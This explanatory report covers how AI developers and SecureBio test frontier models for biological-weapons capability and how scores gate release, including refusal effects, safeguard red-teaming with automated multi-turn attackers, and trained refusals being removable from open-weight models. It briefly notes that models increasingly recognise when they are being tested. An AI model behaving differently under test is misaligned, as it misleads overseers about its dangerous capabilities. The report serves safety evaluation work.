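Doubling the number of runs makes up for a refusal rate of up to 50 percent. To get ten usable results from a model that refuses 90 percent of the time, an evaluator needs about 100 runs. If every run contains a refusal, as on one ABLE task, more runs will not help.

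Excluding runs that contain a refusal also discards any help the model gave after refusing, which can be substantial. On several tasks, GPT-5.5's raw score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal. If a model refuses in 80 percent of its runs and scores 30 percent overall, full marks in the remaining runs would account for only 20 percentage points, so at least 10 points must come from runs in which the model refused and then helped.

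Without a helpful-only version of a model, an evaluator sees mainly the parts of a task that the model does not refuse. In June, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed every other model on each ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. A model may be able to contribute most to dangerous work in those steps, so an average that leaves them out could be misleading.

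Mowshowitz notes that recent system cards also report more signs that models recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in real use, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous skill.

### SecureBio's suite in April and November 2026

SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra about seven months apart. Between the two assessments, it kept its question sets but replaced most of its tests of agents.

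| What the tests cover | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | VCT | VCT and VCT-v2 |
| Human pathogens, molecular biology, rare expertise | HPCT, MBCT, WCB | HPCT, MBCT, WCB |
| Refusals | BioTIER | BioTIER |
| DNA fragment design, programming a laboratory robot | ABC-Bench | – |
| DNA-order screening | ABC-Bench | Advanced Screening Evasion |
| Protein design with biological AI tools | ABLE | – |
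| Rebuilding biological AI tools | – | ReproBAIT |
| Conversations with expert staff | Yes | Yes |

The four question sets remained in use. SecureBio could no longer learn much by comparing new models with human experts, but it could still use the sets to compare models with one another. The November scores rose on some sets and fell on others, whereas they would have clustered near the top if all four sets had been saturated.

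Agents improved quickly on the shorter computer tasks. In the published results for ABC-Bench, at least one model had a perfect score on fragment design and on the robot task, so neither task left room to measure a better model. That probably explains why SecureBio stopped using those two tasks and kept the screening task in a harder form. Saturation is less likely to explain the loss of ABLE. Refusals made ABLE's results hard to use in April, but SecureBio has had helpful-only versions of OpenAI's models since June, which should have reduced that problem.

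Time may have been a factor, since SecureBio had 18 days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, and it tested several configurations of the model. Agent tasks take longer to run and check than written questions, so adding one usually means giving up another.

The change was gradual. In June, SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol both ABLE and ReproBAIT, along with tasks on laboratory robots and DNA screening. Replacing a test can prevent an evaluator from following up its most interesting result. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded on a protein-design task, but SecureBio's November suite no longer had a protein-design test to show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would do better.

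Rebuilding a biological AI tool suits the current abilities of coding agents better than using one that somebody else has set up. It also has no maximum score, because an agent's copy can outperform the original, so the test should take longer to saturate. However, scores above 100 percent may reflect weaknesses in the original tool more than the agent's ability.

### Comparing scores across a change of test

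Replacing a test usually interrupts the trend line because scores on the old and new tests can't be compared directly. Suppose last year's model scored 80 percent on an old test, and this year's model scores 55 percent on a harder one. These two scores aren't enough to tell which model is better. Running last year's model on the new test makes the comparison possible. If it scores 40 percent, the newer model is 15 points ahead.

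Running the old and new versions on the same models provides this link, and both SecureBio and OpenAI have done this for some tests. SecureBio has reported VCT and VCT-v2 scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on two of its three new prediction tests, so the trend lines for those tests start with two models. It also reported results on the two retired tests one last time.

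Two models are enough to spot a large difference between versions, but not to convert scores from one version to the other. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are only about three points apart on the VCT, so their results give little idea of how a model that scored 30 percent on the original would do on VCT-v2. Weak models may depend on shortcuts more than strong ones do, in which case strong models would score similarly on both versions and weak models would not. An evaluator needs to run some older and weaker models on both versions to check this.

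That is easier to do promptly than later, because developers withdraw and replace models. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex, its coding software, still used the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI labelled the two versions by month of release, since the model's name alone would not distinguish them on a chart. OpenAI also warns that the scores it prints for older models may come from later versions and differ from the scores published at launch.

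SecureBio's screening tests show how comparing results from different versions of a test can mislead. With its filters off, GPT-5.5 refused the ABC-Bench task much less often than GPT-6 Astra refused the advanced version. OpenAI's safety training may well have improved, but the advanced version might also trigger more refusals because it appears more hazardous. Testing both models on the same version would separate the two explanations.

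Sometimes the questions stay the same and only the scoring changes. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI adopted a slightly different score for ExploitBench to match the public leaderboard, which together with other technical changes raised results a little. It also replaced the grader for another cybersecurity benchmark after finding that the public one could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw, which had limited how high any model could score. An evaluator that keeps the original answers can apply the new scoring to old models, even ones that are no longer available, at much lower cost than repeating the test.

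### What it costs to replace a test

The VCT cost roughly $1,240 per question. At that rate, replacing OpenAI's 60-question set would cost about $75,000, and replacing the 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench about $190,000. These estimates are rough because the VCT's cost reflects its own methods and many of its questions include images. A large developer can easily afford these sums, but they are significant for a non-profit that maintains more than a dozen measures.

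Finding specialists for a new test is probably harder than finding funding. An expert who wrote a question can't provide a fair baseline for it, so a small field has to supply some people to write the questions and others to answer them. Experts' scores on an old test also can't serve as the baseline for a new one, so OpenAI would need new scores if it replaced TroubleshootingBench.

Human baselines for agent tasks take more time per person, but the fees can be modest. The biologists who took ABC-Bench probably earned about $7,000 in total, which is small compared with the cost of designing and checking the tasks.

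Setting thresholds also takes expert time. OpenAI surveyed 20 independent experts to set the thresholds for the two tests it has now retired, and then had to run another survey for their replacements.

Another drawback of basing tests on unpublished results is that scientists want to publish them. Bio-Probe, one of the exploratory tests that Turner highlights, relies on such results. Once they appear in journals, later models may learn them in training, and OpenAI will need new ones. The same applies to the data behind its Critical tests, which OpenAI is already working to refresh. How long each test stays useful depends on when the scientists plan to publish, and collaborators who agree to wait give up something of value.

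ReproBAIT should be easier to renew. When biologists publish a new tool, SecureBio can turn it into a task without recruiting a panel to write an answer key, although it still has to check that the task is feasible and safe to use.

New models arrive faster than evaluators can usually build tests. Between 9 July and 17 November 2026, OpenAI published safety documents for eight model releases or updates, an average of one every 19 days. They include OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Most of the eight were smaller models or revisions that didn't need harder tests. The flagship releases were further apart, with eight weeks between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and nearly 11 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2.

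At that pace, five or six flagship models would appear while an evaluator spent a year on a new test. An evaluator who waits until a test is saturated before starting on its replacement will therefore go several releases without one. OpenAI avoided this gap for its Critical tests by starting on replacements before it tested GPT-6 Astra. It has published doubts about its High tests since July but has not announced any replacements for them.

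## How test results decide whether and how a model is released

A test score affects a release only if the developer has decided in advance what it will do when a model reaches that score. Several leading developers have published such rules in safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that worry them and the protections each capability requires.

### How a gate works

To decide whether a model can be released, a developer first describes a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. It then chooses tests relevant to that capability, sets a warning score for each, and decides which stronger safeguards a model must have before release if it seems to have the capability. A model that stays below the warning scores can be released with ordinary safeguards, but one that exceeds them has to wait until the stronger safeguards are ready.

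The description defines the capability level, and test scores are only evidence of whether a model has reached it. Someone at the company therefore has to judge whether the scores show the capability described, and most disputes about these frameworks concern that judgement.

The outcome often depends on whether a developer restricts a model only when tests show that it is dangerous, or restricts every model that tests have not shown to be safe. In biology, the first rule would almost never lead to restrictions, because stand-in tests can seldom prove danger. Developers have mostly adopted the second rule and restrict a model when they can no longer rule out a dangerous capability.

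A simple calculation supports this choice. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate science they block. The safeguards are worth having if

p × H > C.

If the harm from a dangerous model (H) is 200 times the cost of precautions (C), a developer should act once the probability of danger (p) exceeds half a percent. Nobody knows the real ratio, but a pandemic would do so much harm that the developer doesn't need to be close to certain before acting. A company might act too late because it bears much of C itself, through lost customers and engineering time, while most of H would fall on other people.

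Later testing can confirm a precautionary rating, as it did in cybersecurity. While preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. It then tested the model on widely used software in a supervised laboratory, where the model found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. By the release in September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Biology has no equally direct test, so a precautionary rating there can last for years without anyone confirming or refuting it.

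### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025, reducing the levels to two. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High is for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical is for models that could open new ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

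In biology, the High level covers a model that could help a novice with a known pathogen, and the Critical level covers one that could help an expert with a novel pathogen. The Critical level also covers a model that, when connected to the necessary equipment, could engineer or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. This is why OpenAI is interested in how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can run alone.

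Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Safeguards during development matter because an unreleased model can still be stolen, or misused by an employee.

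A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership decides whether those safeguards are sufficient. Both groups relied on an internal safeguards report for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's published summary of the report omits details an attacker could use, so outsiders can follow the argument but cannot check all of it.

### ChatGPT agent

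OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, on 17 July 2025. The model could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI stated in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that it was activating the High safeguards anyway.

A helpful-only version of the model scored no higher than earlier models on 350 virology questions, though all of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40 percent. It scored higher than any previous OpenAI model on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but below the median expert. Specialists from the consultancy Signature Science tried to use it to design new threats and found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

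Experts who worked with the model were more concerned. OpenAI gave seven specialists three to five hours each with a helpful-only version, and they rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields. But they also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

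SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent showed a clear gain over OpenAI's o3 only on questions where searching the literature could help. It picked ten World Class Biology questions that depend on such searches and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. If every question had a 15 percent chance of a right answer, a model no better than o3 would get at least four right about 5 percent of the time. Choosing questions that o3 usually got wrong also tilted the comparison against o3. On the 15 hardest virology questions SecureBio chose, ChatGPT agent did no better than o3.

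None of this clearly showed that the model had crossed the High threshold. OpenAI based its decision on the trend instead. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model over the threshold.

This is a good argument, because comparing each model only with the one before it can hide any amount of progress. Suppose a developer would worry about a five-point rise, and each release gains three points. After four releases the score has risen by 12 points, yet no single comparison has caused concern. Treating a model as High because of accumulated gains avoids this problem, although it doesn't settle which of the small steps should have counted.

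OpenAI also gave up fairly little by making this decision, because it had the High safeguards ready and could still release the model. The case shows that OpenAI would accept extra precautions on uncertain evidence, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a product on the same evidence.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic reached a similar decision two months earlier. Its policy at the time used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which paired each level of capability with deployment and security standards. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for the third level, ASL-3, with four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, classifiers that filter requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of finished answers, and a process for finding and closing new ways around the safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution about seven months later,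 when it released Claude Opus 4. It could act at once because it had begun building the protections well before test results made them necessary.

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), still uses ASL-3 as the name for a set of protections but is no longer organised entirely around numbered levels. Its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons resemble OpenAI's.

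| Developer | Level | What the model could do | What the developer plans or requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Meaningfully help a novice with a known pathogen | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Help an expert create a novel threat, or complete the process itself | Sufficient safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | ASL-3 protections or better |
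| Anthropic | Novel weapons | Stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | At least ASL-3 protections, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers on detection and response |

Anthropic defines the novel-weapons threshold in unusual detail. It considers a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities, and asks whether the model would let that team do without a specialist it would have to recruit if it had only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The 2023 baseline does not move up with each new model, which prevents the problem OpenAI faced with ChatGPT agent.

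The policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and it expects to meet this standard itself. For novel weapons, the more dangerous level, it recommends a higher standard. This would probably mean security close to RAND's SL4, which is meant to withstand most standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations. The policy does not say that Anthropic expects to meet this higher standard.

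Anthropic also declines to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, arguing that the field is changing too fast. It asks for a well-supported argument instead. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are easier to check from outside, since anyone can compare a score with a threshold, such as 55.8 with 31. But scores don't settle OpenAI's decision either, and a written argument can include evidence that no single score captures. Anthropic acknowledges that people can disagree about whether an argument succeeds, which is a weakness of this approach.

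### Google DeepMind's early warnings

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a "critical capability level" for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to cause severe additional expected harm. The company also sets lower alert thresholds so that it has warning before a model reaches that level. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and it added protections as a precaution.

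The faster models improve between tests, the further below the danger level an alert should be set. If scores can rise by ten points from one round of testing to the next, an alert five points below the danger level could come too late. OpenAI and Anthropic also leave a safety margin by acting when they can't rule a capability out, but the size of that margin is left to judgement.

Once a Google DeepMind model reaches the level itself, the company writes a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A governing body within the company must find the case adequate before general release. All three developers use much the same procedure, in which tests trigger a requirement, staff argue that the safeguards meet it, and senior people inside the company decide.

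### After a model is rated High

In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz quotes the company's conclusion that both models "meet" the High threshold, which is firmer than the precautionary language it had used for ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra. Results on the High tests had fallen slightly, so higher scores do not explain the firmer wording. OpenAI may now consider the question settled.

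Every new model now receives the same rating, so the rating no longer helps decide between them. Release now depends mainly on whether the safeguards work and whether the model is approaching a Critical rating.

Developers test safeguards by attacking them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. It counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This is a demanding measure. If each attempt has an independent probability f of getting through, the chance that the safeguard survives all n is

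(1 − f)ⁿ.

If attempts to get past a safeguard were independent and each had a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the safeguard would have a 37 percent chance of withstanding 100 of them. To have a 90 percent chance, it could fail no more than about once in 1,000 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a method that works once will often work again. An average refusal rate of 99 percent is therefore a poor guide to how long a safeguard would hold up against a determined attacker.

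OpenAI's attacks on GPT-6 Astra targeted the model without its filters, so they tested only one layer of protection. An attacker on the public service would also have to get past the filters and avoid monitoring that can lead OpenAI to close their account. OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as possibly high-risk.

The model did better than its predecessors, but later models do not always keep such gains. Before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that resistance to these attacks had fallen, and it adjusted how both models respond to high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considers this only a partial fix. OpenAI separately restored the trained refusals that SecureBio had noticed were missing. A developer that rated GPT-6.2 High and assumed last year's safeguards still worked would have missed both problems.

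It is harder to judge whether Critical is near. GPT-6 Astra fell short of the threshold on all four prediction tests, and Turner quotes experts who found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at thinking up new threats. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident that they don't. He would worry more if the models were not already Critical in cybersecurity.

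That makes some sense, because many safeguards protect the model regardless of which hazard prompted them. OpenAI responded to GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating by encrypting stored copies of the model, monitoring its use inside the company and restricting early internal access. A Critical rating in biology would call for similar measures. But encryption wouldn't stop an expert from misusing the released model through an ordinary account. OpenAI would need stronger biological filters or tighter limits on who can use the model to guard against that.

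Weak safeguards can delay a model's release even if no new capability has appeared. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause shows that a leading developer will hold back a product while it improves its safeguards, which the 2025 ratings had not shown. It is not by itself evidence of an alarming biology result, because misuse also includes cyberattacks.

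### Release by type of user

A developer can release a model to only some users. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, at the US government's request, and continued testing before releasing it more widely. For GPT-Rosalind, its series of models for life-science research, OpenAI has made restricted access a lasting arrangement.

Filters particularly hinder the people GPT-Rosalind is meant for. A vaccine developer may need to ask many questions that resemble an attacker's, and no classifier can tell the two apart from the words alone. Trust-based access adds information about who is asking. Anthropic described the same idea in 2024. It would vet prospective partners for trustworthiness and for how beneficial their work was, and this vetting would make up for looser filters.

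OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company limited access to the model to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with beneficial projects and strong security. The access programme then grew quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Who could apply or gain access |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Vetted biodefence developers and US government partners |
| 3 June | Trusted organisations, in a research preview of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
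| 11 September | Eligible organisations worldwide |
| 15 October | Eligible academic laboratories, with sponsored access |

The May announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, argues that advanced AI should give defenders an advantage, which is a reason to give them capable models early. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says that the series left its research preview in September and that eligible organisations would receive later models as they came out. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* extended access to university groups that might not have been able to pay for it.

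GPT-Rosalind-6 followed on 30 October. OpenAI ran the same kinds of biology tests on it as on its general models, and lists trust-based access among the safeguards, alongside the model's own behaviour and the system's filters. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a subscription does not bring access, and even within an eligible organisation only approved users can use the model. However, anyone can use a related software package with OpenAI's general models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* says the package connects models to more than 50 public databases and biology tools.

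This arrangement protects the public only if the vetting works. An approved scientist might have bad intentions or have their account stolen. If one approved user in 20,000 were dangerous, a programme with 200 users would probably have none, while one with 100,000 would have about five. OpenAI therefore has to vet or monitor users more closely as the programme grows. SecureBio points out that trained refusals also matter more here, because they remain when a developer turns the filters off.

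Selecting users also makes the High level, which concerns novices, less relevant, because novices without an institution cannot easily get into such a programme. Most of the people who do get in are experts, and the Critical level concerns them. Low scores on the Critical tests are therefore a more important condition for offering GPT-Rosalind-6 than the name "trusted access" might suggest.

### Open weights

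A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Once a developer publishes this file, users can run the model on computers the developer doesn't control.

Most of the protections in Anthropic's ASL-3 list stop working once people can download the model. A person running a private copy can leave out the classifiers. The developer has no accounts to vet or close, and it cannot see what anyone asks. A bug bounty, which pays people to report ways round the safeguards, can still reveal a weakness, but the developer can fix it only in the next model. The downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but someone with modest resources can train them away. Deleting the original download doesn't help, because copies will remain on machines the developer doesn't know about.

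The frameworks set standards for security as well as for filters because stealing a closed model's weights would have nearly the same effect as publishing them.

The decision to release an open-weight model has to depend almost entirely on its capability, including what it could do after someone modifies it to be more dangerous. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version did not reach the High capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If it had, the framework would have required safeguards that the company could not attach to a published file.

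Meta, known in AI for its open-weight models, took a similar position in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. It said it would not release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk to moderate. Removing hazardous material from the training data is one of the few ways to reduce risk that can still work after the weights are published.

A developer can argue that publishing a model adds little risk if equally capable models are already free to download, and this is often true of a single release. But OpenAI rejected the same comparison with the latest model for ChatGPT agent, and a series of small increases by different developers could take freely available models well past High. Comparing each model with a fixed reference point, such as Anthropic's world of 2023, would capture the accumulated change. An open-weight developer also has to leave a wider margin than a closed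 one, because its model may become more useful to an attacker as other people build better tools for it.

### Who sets the thresholds

With all these gates, the company that wants to release the model also defines the dangerous level, chooses the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rules. This could bias decisions even without deliberate dishonesty, because many of the choices are close and a company under commercial pressure could repeatedly settle them in its own favour.

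The result of OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge depends on which threshold is used. OpenAI's indicative threshold is the experts' pooled score of 80 percent. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that the expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 percent, and that every model it tested had beaten that score but none had reached 80 percent. If OpenAI had used the 80th-percentile expert's score, as it now does on its other question sets, models would have crossed the threshold by the summer of 2025 without any correction for refusals. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High anyway, so the higher threshold did not change that decision, but it made the published results look more reassuring.

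Anthropic has changed its own rules. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but whatever the reason for it, the change made the standard easier to meet. In 2024, after finishing a round of evaluations three days late, the company lengthened the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the old deadline encouraged rushed work. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also gives a model more time to improve before it is tested again.

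The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic had not yet faced that situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to announce any such change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

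The argument is persuasive because one company's restraint cannot make the whole field safe. But every developer can make the same argument, and if each one loosens its rules because it expects the others to, all of them end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. Anthropic has responded with further commitments that apply when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

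Developers also reply that they wrote their thresholds before anyone had seen the models in question, so some were bound to be wrong. Anthropic calls its policy a living document and has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some revisions made the policy more demanding, such as the one in March 2025 that added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. A developer that could never revise its framework would have to keep using tests that models had saturated and focusing on threats that experts no longer considered the most likely.

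Publishing each revision lets outsiders see that a rule has changed, but not whether the change affected a decision. A developer could show this by judging its next model under both the old and new rules and reporting both results. The revision would matter little if both rules led to the same decision, but if only the new rule allowed the release, readers would know to ask why the rule was changed.

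Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has had the power to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether those arguments are good enough. Its critics largely agree, but until a third-party body exists to do this, Anthropic continues to make the decision itself.

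In biology, the record so far supports the critics less than they might expect, because OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted stricter protections before they had proof that the protections were needed. But those protections were ready, and the companies still sold the models. A Critical rating could interrupt development itself, which would hurt a developer far more, and OpenAI's thresholds for that level rest partly on opinion. The developers' own judgement will therefore matter most in deciding whether a model has reached that level.

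## What developers publish about these tests, and what the law requires

Outsiders can check a company's judgement about a model only against what the company discloses. Much of this is in system cards, also called model reports, where a single percentage can depend on several choices that readers don't see. For example, whether GPT-6 Astra passes OpenAI's 60-question set depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Since 2025, researchers have reviewed these documents to see whether they give readers enough detail to judge a result. The European Union and California now require some disclosure by law.

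### A checklist for model reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 items, in six groups, that a model report should state about each chemical or biological benchmark. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors, most of them from GovAI, METR and SecureBio, consulted 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society.

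| Group | Items | What the report should state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and kind of attacker, the scores that would suggest danger or safety, an example question | A test may have little to do with the threat |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, how graders worked and how far they agreed | Format and marking can move a score a long way |
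| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and time limits | A low score may come from refusals or a poor set-up |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, margin of error, number of runs, results under other conditions | A small difference may be chance |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they scored and under what conditions, or why there were none | A percentage means little by itself |
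| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, time for review, disagreements | The conclusion may not follow from the scores |

Some items are alternatives, so usually at most 23 apply to a single test. For example, a developer describes either its human graders or its automated grader, and either its human baseline or its reason for not having one.

McCaslin and colleagues expect a model's average and best scores to be the most informative in most cases. The average describes typical behaviour, but a single dangerous answer, which the best score can reveal, may matter more. They also want developers to report which safeguards were active in each test. Removing safeguards usually reveals more of what a model can do, but OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. Further training to remove refusals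 may have damaged the model's other abilities, so results from both versions are useful.

STREAM covers how much time people in a human baseline had, which tools they could use and what motivated them to do well. In ABC-Bench, for example, the biologists had to write code, and a reader who did not know this would overestimate the models' lead.

One item covers what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered its interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Without that record, readers cannot tell whether the developer chose its threshold before or after seeing the scores. The developer can still change its mind later if it acknowledges the change.

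Under STREAM, developers should also report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and forecast how much better the model might perform in three to six months as people find new ways to use it. For open-weight models the forecast should cover 12 to 24 months, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

All this information has to be in the model report itself. The report loses credit if it omits a human baseline that the benchmark's creators published elsewhere. The rule is strict, but copying a few figures from an existing paper takes little work and saves readers from having to find them.

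Each item is worth half a point at the minimum level and one point at the full level. The points measure only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for carefully documenting a bad benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a project to combine published evaluation results in a common format, warns that developers could use completeness scores for "safetywashing", presenting good documentation as evidence of rigorous testing. Adding up the points would also give every item equal weight, so a report that fully met 20 of 23 items would score 87 percent even if the three it missed were the model version, the active safeguards and the human experts' scores.

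### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of STREAM's authors, published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. They applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about biology for a useful comparison, so the results describe the industry's better reports. All three reports came out before STREAM, so they could not have been written to fit the checklist.

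Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests and recorded their reasons, though one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and invited each company's safety team to object before finalising the results.

Of the 23 items, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. The reports met far fewer items for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

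Companies often left out details that a competitor had included. For example, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only the other two gave a human baseline. Many reports included basic information about how the company had prompted its model, but none gave an example question, a full account of the prompting and tools, or specific conditions that would have changed its conclusion.

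The missing details could change a reader's view of a model. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on the VCT, which suggested no progress, but it had used a format in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio tested both models in its harder multiple-answer format, on a slightly different set of questions, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended format, which had not been published when OpenAI released its report. Still, a warning that the easier format might not show differences between strong models would have helped readers.

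In its chart, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was roughly level with them on the other three. They acknowledge that the VCT comparison favoured the model, because Gemini was tested on an easier format than the virologists were.

Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan. Publishing one redacted example would have made this clear, with much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set.

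### How much of the testing was benchmarks

In June 2025, Epoch AI counted the biological tests in the latest model reports by type. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

These shares come from one report per company and very few tests: four of Anthropic's ten, two of OpenAI's four and four of Google DeepMind's five. Reclassifying one OpenAI test would move its share by 25 percentage points. Epoch AI used a narrow definition, counting only closed questions that a computer marks. OpenAI's other two tests were sets of open-ended questions, so under a broader definition its share would be 100 percent. Three of Anthropic's ten tests were uplift trials or red-team exercises, which the broader definition would still exclude, so the difference between the two companies was larger than the published figures suggest.

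A count of tests doesn't measure how much effort each one took or how much it influenced the company's decision. A two-day trial with human participants and a one-hour multiple-choice test each count once, though the company may give one far more weight.

Epoch AI looked at eight developers and found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said publicly whether they had run biological tests on their models. STREAM can identify gaps in a report, but it can't help a reader judge a test that a company has never mentioned.

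### Whether reports have improved

Reports had been getting longer before STREAM, though not at every developer. Anthropic devoted several paragraphs to biological tests in its Claude 3 report and more than ten pages in its Claude 4 report about 15 months later. OpenAI's section on biology was substantially shorter in its o3 report than in its earlier o1 and o3-mini reports.

Reed and colleagues called for repeat reviews of newer models, but nobody appears to have published one that applies STREAM to system cards from 2026. Individual documents suggest progress. Epoch AI had found no clear warning scores for individual tests in the 2025 reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave such scores, described the scientists behind its baselines and reported results with and without the refusal adjustment. It also said that laboratory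 studies with people could change its conclusion that the model was High, which partly answers STREAM's question about what would change a developer's mind.

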